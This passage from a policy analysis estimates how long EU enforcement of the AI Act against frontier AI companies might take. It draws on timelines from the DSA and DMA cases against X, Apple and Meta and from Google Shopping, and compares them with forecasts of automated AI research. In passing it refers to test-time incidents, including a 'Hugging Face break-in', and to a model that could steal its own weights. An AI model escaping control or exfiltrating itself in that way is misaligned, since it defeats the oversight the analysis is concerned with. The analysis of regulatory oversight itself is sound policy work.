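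The X case took almost twice as long. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) describes the three breaches behind the fine: anyone could buy the blue checkmark that had once shown an account was genuine, X's public database of advertisements contained errors, and researchers had trouble getting data. An AI case is likely to resemble this one more than the Apple and Meta cases, because the Commission would have to judge whether a company had done enough, and the company would hold some of the evidence.

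The completed cases make the Commission look faster than it is, because the slow ones haven't finished. The Commission's list shows that it has opened DSA proceedings over 13 services and fined three. Many requests for information have led to no case. The Commission sent Amazon and YouTube their first requests in November 2023, and three years later it had not opened proceedings against either. Traditional competition cases take even longer. According to PYMNTS's summary of an article by legal author Hanke, a 2025 Commission study found that decisions to prohibit a company's conduct took 45 months on average, and decisions to accept commitments took 26.

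### How long the courts take

A company that challenges a Commission decision goes first to the General Court in Luxembourg. The loser can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

The best-known example is Google Shopping, a competition case in which the Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), the Commission issued its decision on 27 June 2017, the General Court ruled on 10 November 2021 and the Court of Justice ruled on 10 September 2024. The fine was therefore in dispute for more than seven years after the Commission's decision.

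Most cases are much faster. In 2025, the General Court took 18.9 months on average (Riehle) and the Court of Justice took 16.7 months (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judicial statistics 2025*, 2026). But the General Court's average includes many disputes about trade marks and other intellectual property, which are often simpler than a challenge to a new technology law. *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) shows that the General Court received 21 cases on digital markets and services between 2023 and 2025 and completed only five.

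Apple's challenge to its gatekeeper status is probably a better guide. Apple went to court on 16 November 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *General Court dismissed Apple's challenges to gatekeeper designation*, and lost on 8 July 2026, almost 32 months later. The General Court can rule more quickly if it agrees to fast-track a case. It rejected a similar challenge by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in about eight months.

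X's challenge to its DSA fine was still pending in September 2026. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) describes it as the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach the General Court. Apple's appeal against its DMA fine is also pending, according to REVERA's *EU General Court Rejects Apple's Challenge to Gatekeeper Designation Under DMA*. So three years after the Commission opened its case against X, the courts have not yet decided whether the Commission's first DSA fine will stand.

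### If the first AI case opens in January 2027

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, as Stanciuc reported. Suppose the first one opens in January 2027 and ends in a fine. At the speed of the Apple and Meta cases, the Commission would issue the fine in February 2028:

January 2027 + 13 months = February 2028

At the speed of the X case, it would do so in January 2029:

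January 2027 + 24 months = January 2029

The company would then have two months to go to court. The next table adds those two months and the time the General Court might take.

| Speed of the General Court | Ruling if the fine comes in February 2028 | Ruling if the fine comes in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track, as for ByteDance (8 months) | December 2028 | November 2029 |
| Average in 2025 (19 months) | November 2029 | October 2030 |
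| Apple's gatekeeper case (32 months) | December 2030 | November 2031 |
| Google Shopping (about 50 months) | June 2032 | May 2033 |

An appeal to the Court of Justice would add a year and a half if it took the average time, or almost three years if it took as long as the Google Shopping appeal. In the slowest combination, the final judgment would come in March 2036.

To impose a fine by the end of 2027 at the speed of the Apple and Meta cases, the Commission would have to open its case by November 2026. At the speed of the X case, it would have had to do so by January 2026, before it had any power to fine a provider. For the General Court to rule by the end of 2029 at the speed of Apple's gatekeeper case, the Commission would have to issue the fine by February 2027, about a month after opening proceedings.

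### Which tests would the regime pass before a jump?

The next table compares this calendar with jumps in 2027, 2029 and 2040. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down. The year 2029 is close to Kokotajlo's more cautious forecast of August 2026, and 2040 is Erdil's median for full automation. The table assumes each jump comes on the last day of its year, which gives the AI Office as much time as possible.

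| Test | Jump in 2027 | Jump in 2029 | Jump in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Released models only; internal models disputed | Internal models too, if a court or lawmakers have settled the question | Probably yes |
| Reports | Received, but perhaps not checked | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Possible | Likely | Yes |
| Decision | Only through a fast route or a simple case | Yes, at either speed | Yes |
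| Court | Very unlikely | Possible, if the General Court takes 19 months or less | Yes |

A jump earlier in 2027 would leave the Office with much less. One of Lifland and colleagues' methods gives February 2027, a month after the case is assumed to open. The extension for earlier models would still have six months left.

The evaluation test in 2027 depends mostly on what the Office chooses to do. In the X case, the Commission requested access to the platform's programming interfaces 13 months after it opened proceedings. At that speed, it would order access to an AI model in February 2028. But the AI Act lets the Office order access without opening proceedings, so a test in the first half of 2027 is realistic if the Office has evaluators ready.

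The court test is the hardest to pass by 2029, although an early ruling on a smaller dispute might help. The General Court ruled on ByteDance's gatekeeper status nine months before the Commission issued its first DMA fines. Similarly, if the Commission ordered access to an unreleased model in March 2027 and the company went to court in May, a judgment could arrive in January 2028 if fast-tracked, or in December 2028 if not. That judgment might settle whether the Act covers models that only a company's staff use, which is more important than the size of any fine.

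By 2040, even the slowest case would have ended more than four years earlier. The greater danger then would be an outdated law. Lawmakers wrote the Act for the models of the early 2020s, but they would have had many years to amend it.

### Why the first decision could come sooner

The Commission can act within months when it considers a case urgent. On 22 April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for activities such as watching videos, and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok had suspended the rewards by 24 April. According to the Commission's list, the company's commitments became binding on 5 August, 105 days after the case opened. An AI case opened in mid-January 2027 would end around 30 April if it took the same time.

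TikTok Lite was an unusually easy case, though, because TikTok could switch off one feature and keep its main business. An AI company might agree just as quickly to keep its models off the internet during tests, but it would fight much harder against an order to stop using its best model for research.

The Commission could also pass the decision test with a simple case. For example, it asked companies in August 2026 about missing summaries of their training data, and if it took as long as the French authority did, it could fine one of those companies in April 2027. The fine would show that the procedure works but do little about the dangers of automated AI research.

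Companies also sometimes change their behaviour long before the courts finish. Google told Kroet's outlet, Euronews, that it changed its shopping service in 2017 to comply with the Commission's decision, seven years before the final judgment. Meta offered a new version of its advertising choice in November 2024, five months before it was fined (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). A regulator's questions alone might prompt an AI company to improve its safeguards, since safeguards cost much less than a long dispute.

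Bellissens notes that after the fine, X had 60 working days to explain what it would do about the checkmark, and 90 to fix the other two problems. The Commission accepted X's action plan on 15 July 2026, seven months after the fine and almost 31 months after the case opened. If an AI case opened in January 2027 and followed that schedule, the Commission would approve the company's action plan in August 2029.

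### Why it could come later

Under the DMA, the Commission must try to decide such cases within 12 months, which helps explain why the Apple and Meta cases took 13. The AI Act has no such target, so 13 months would probably be a good result for a case under that law.

The first AI cases would also raise more basic legal questions than the Apple case did. Apple disputed whether it had broken the rules, but nobody doubted that the App Store was operating in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act doesn't apply to the July incidents because the models were in testing. The Commission would have to win that argument and then show that the companies' precautions were inadequate, with no earlier judgment to follow. It may take longer to reach a decision to make sure that the decision holds up in court.

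The Commission has reason to be careful. The General Court largely upheld its Google Shopping decision but annulled part of it, because the Commission had not proved that Google had harmed competition in general search. In June 2026 an EU court partly sided with Meta in another dispute with the Commission (Euronews, *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission*, 2026). A month later, however, the General Court dismissed Apple's challenges over the App Store and iOS (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital services*, 2026). If the first AI Act decision failed in court, the Commission might have to start again, and other companies under investigation would cite the judgment.

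The US government might support the company in court. In September 2026 the US Department of Justice asked to intervene in support of X and its owner, Elon Musk. It accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies that are "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That objection would be stronger in a case about a test on American servers than in one about a social network with over 100 million European users. An intervention wouldn't prevent the Commission from issuing a decision, but it could make doing so politically harder.

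AI models also change while enforcement cases are under way. Meta changed the advertising choice it offered users in November 2024, so the Commission's fine covered only the eight months before that. Munch notes that officials were still assessing the new version when they announced the fine. AI companies replace their products much more often. A fine in February 2028 for the Hugging Face break-in would come 19 months after the event, when the models involved would probably be obsolete.

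Kokotajlo's assumption that the excess of coding uplift over 1 doubles every five months gives an idea of how much could change during a case:

13 months: 2^(13 ÷ 5) ≈ 6 times

24 months: 2^(24 ÷ 5) ≈ 28 times

The assumption may be too aggressive, and the growth would slow or change form at some point. But even with a doubling time of ten months, the boost AI gives engineers would grow more than fivefold during a 24-month case. The Commission could reduce this problem by ordering a company to fix its testing procedures, which apply to each new model, instead of a fault in one model.

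### Does the speed of enforcement matter?

In an article summarised by PYMNTS, Hanke warns that long cases weaken remedies in fast-moving digital markets, where the damage may be irreversible by the time of the decision. He considers urgent orders as a possible way to act sooner. He is writing about competition law, but the argument is stronger for an AI model that could steal its own weights or help someone build a weapon, because no later decision could undo that.

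The open letter's signatories want the Commission to follow its requests for information with every other step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removing a model from the market. Their second demand, for the ability to verify companies' claims, would probably help more in 2027. The Commission can't do much to shorten a court case, but it could hire people this winter who can check a company's test results.

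In *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the decisions but doubted that such low fines would change the companies' behaviour. If EDRi is right, imposing the first AI fine a year earlier would achieve little unless the fine also came with an order.

There is also a case for worrying less about speed, because the Office can use information without waiting for a fine. According to Uuk, on 16 November 2026 it briefed the Advisory Forum, a group of outside representatives that advises on the Act, about recent developments in AI, including the automation of AI research. If companies' answers showed that AI was about to take over that research, the Commission could warn governments the same week, and their response would not depend on a court in Luxembourg.

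The usefulness of that warning would depend on how truthful the answers were, which the Office would have trouble checking before late 2027. It would also depend on governments having a way to act on the information. The AI Act can't provide the industry-wide pause or international agreement that Lifland and colleagues want.

The EU is already trying to reach a global agreement on AI. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported in November that Brussels hoped the Democrats' midterm victory would make the United States more willing to negotiate. Commission President von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with the new Congress but said it would take time.
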